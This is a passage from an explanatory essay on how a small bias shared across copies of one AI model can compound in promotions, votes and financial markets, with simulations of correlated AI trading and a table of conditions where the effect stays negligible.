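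That result requires the lean to favour the same group at every stage. If a different manager decides at each of the seven stages, and four favour men while three favour women by the same amount, women get 48 percent of the top jobs. Using one model to rate people at all seven stages has the same effect as using seven managers who share the same prejudice.

The large effect also depends on rating people afresh for each promotion. If the company rates everyone once and reuses the scores, the seven promotions amount to a single choice of the top 1 in 128, and women get 43 percent of the top jobs. So although reusing a score can shut the same applicant out everywhere, it widens the gap between groups less than rating people again with the same bias does.

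Psychologists disagreed about whether small biases build up like this when they debated the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate, for example, Black or white faces with good or bad words. One review of past studies had found an average correlation of 0.236 between scores on tests about race and discriminatory behaviour or judgments, and another had found 0.148. The lower figure means the scores explain about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour.

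In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (2015), Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argued that even the lower correlation was large enough to matter to a society, because a bias can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, who had found the lower figure, replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that the test predicts discrimination poorly even in the laboratory, and that calculations of the bias's effect on society relied on untested and probably untenable assumptions about the much messier conditions outside it.

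Neither side disputed that small effects add up if they repeat in one direction and nothing corrects them, but they disagreed about whether anyone had shown that this happens. The claim that effects repeat in one direction is easier to defend for copies of one AI model than it was for people who took the IAT, because the copies share their parameters. Whether the effects go uncorrected is as uncertain for AI as it was for the IAT, since a promotion panel can overrule a rating and a rejected candidate can find another employer.

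### Everyone acting at once

Timing matters most when people acting at once interfere with each other. Suppose a thousand savers will each sell the same fund if their adviser's risk score for it reaches 70, and a neutral score today would be 69.5. If they all use one model, nobody sells when the model has no lean, and all thousand sell when it leans 1 point upwards. If each has a separate human adviser, and the advisers' scores vary around 69.5 with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 480 savers sell. Adding 1 point to every adviser's score raises that to about 520.

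On most days the shared model's lean has no effect. If the neutral score is 60, nobody using the model sells, with or without the lean, whereas the same 1-point lean among the human advisers would raise sales from 159 to 184. Over many days the two leans might cause a similar number of extra sales, but the model's would come all at once, when the fund may have too few buyers.

This kind of crowding is much older than AI. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, recalls that in October 1987 investors had $60–90 billion of shares managed by formulas that sold automatically as prices fell. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and follow similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. According to the report, their selling seems to have contributed to a recent rise in French borrowing costs.

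The Bank's Financial Policy Committee is also concerned that many AI agents responding to similar information could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments, even if each agent works as intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). But the committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far. In a survey by the Bank and another regulator, 22 percent of firms had agents with conditional autonomy and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

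The evidence that AI traders would crowd together comes from simulations. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that pushed the price towards the asset's true value. What remained was so correlated that averaging any number of models would still leave about half of one model's variance. By the earlier formula, they are equivalent to about two independent traders. The behaviour of more capable pairs of models was more correlated.

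Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market. With sound information, AI traders kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did, and adding more AI traders brought prices closer still. The researchers then gave every trader commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When AI did all the trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The experiment shows how shared errors spread through a market, but the false claim was large and every trader received it, so the result doesn't show that a slight lean would do similar damage.

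Kohli's simulation suggests that shared risk rules may be a greater danger than shared opinions. Its AI agents managed the savings of many clients, and their views were equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients there were. These views mostly moved money between shares, which crowded particular shares but did not make the whole market fall. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut every client's risk at the same moment. Spreading clients among more AI providers changed the losses from such selling by only 0.2 percent. Combining varied rule settings, slower trades and limits on how much the agents could trade at once reduced them by 63 percent.

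*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment with the opposite result. Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a classic test of herding that was originally run with financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and copy earlier decisions, appeared in at most 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'.

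But copying is only one cause of crowding. A thousand copies of a model that ignore each other can still sell together if they read the same news and interpret it the same way. Neither kind of experiment settles what happens in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between central banks, is building a simulated market to find out which conditions make AI portfolio managers' decisions more alike.

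### Where the lean stays negligible

A wide margin is the most reliable protection. If a vote would otherwise go 60 to 40, a lean has to switch 10 percent of all voters to produce a tie. With AI users making up 21 percent of the electorate, nearly half of them would have to change sides.

Users who already know a lot take on less of the model's lean. A resident who gives the model the same weight as each of nine other sources takes on a tenth of its lean, provided the other sources haven't picked up the same lean from the model or its training text.

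Models that lean in opposite directions would also protect a population, but only if people use them about equally. Kohli cites an estimate that one provider had 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. If that provider's model leaned 1 point one way and every rival leaned 1 point the other way, users would still get an average lean of 0.61 points in the dominant provider's direction. And models from different companies often lean the same way.

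Independent review can remove most of the harm from wrong decisions about individuals. In the earlier lending example, the shared program wrongly refused ten of a thousand creditworthy people. Suppose a loan officer reconsiders every refusal without seeing the program's reasons, and wrongly refuses one in ten creditworthy people, as the human officers in that example did. If the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, only one of the ten is still refused. If the officer asks the same model for advice, all ten may still be refused.

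| Type of outcome | A small shared lean can matter if | It stays negligible if |
|---|---|---|
| Vote or average opinion | The shift exceeds half the winning margin, and many voters are near the point of changing sides | The margin is wide, few people consult the model on the subject, or they have good information from elsewhere |
| Number of people at an extreme | A few extreme people have a large effect, and they absorb the lean too | Those people ignore the model, or differences between human advisers matter far more |
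| Series of decisions about one person | The same lean enters a fresh judgment at each stage | Different stages lean different ways, or someone independent reviews the decisions |
| Many people acting at once | They share a threshold for acting, the advice is close to it, and the market or road has little spare capacity | They act at different times or use different thresholds, or there is room for all of them |
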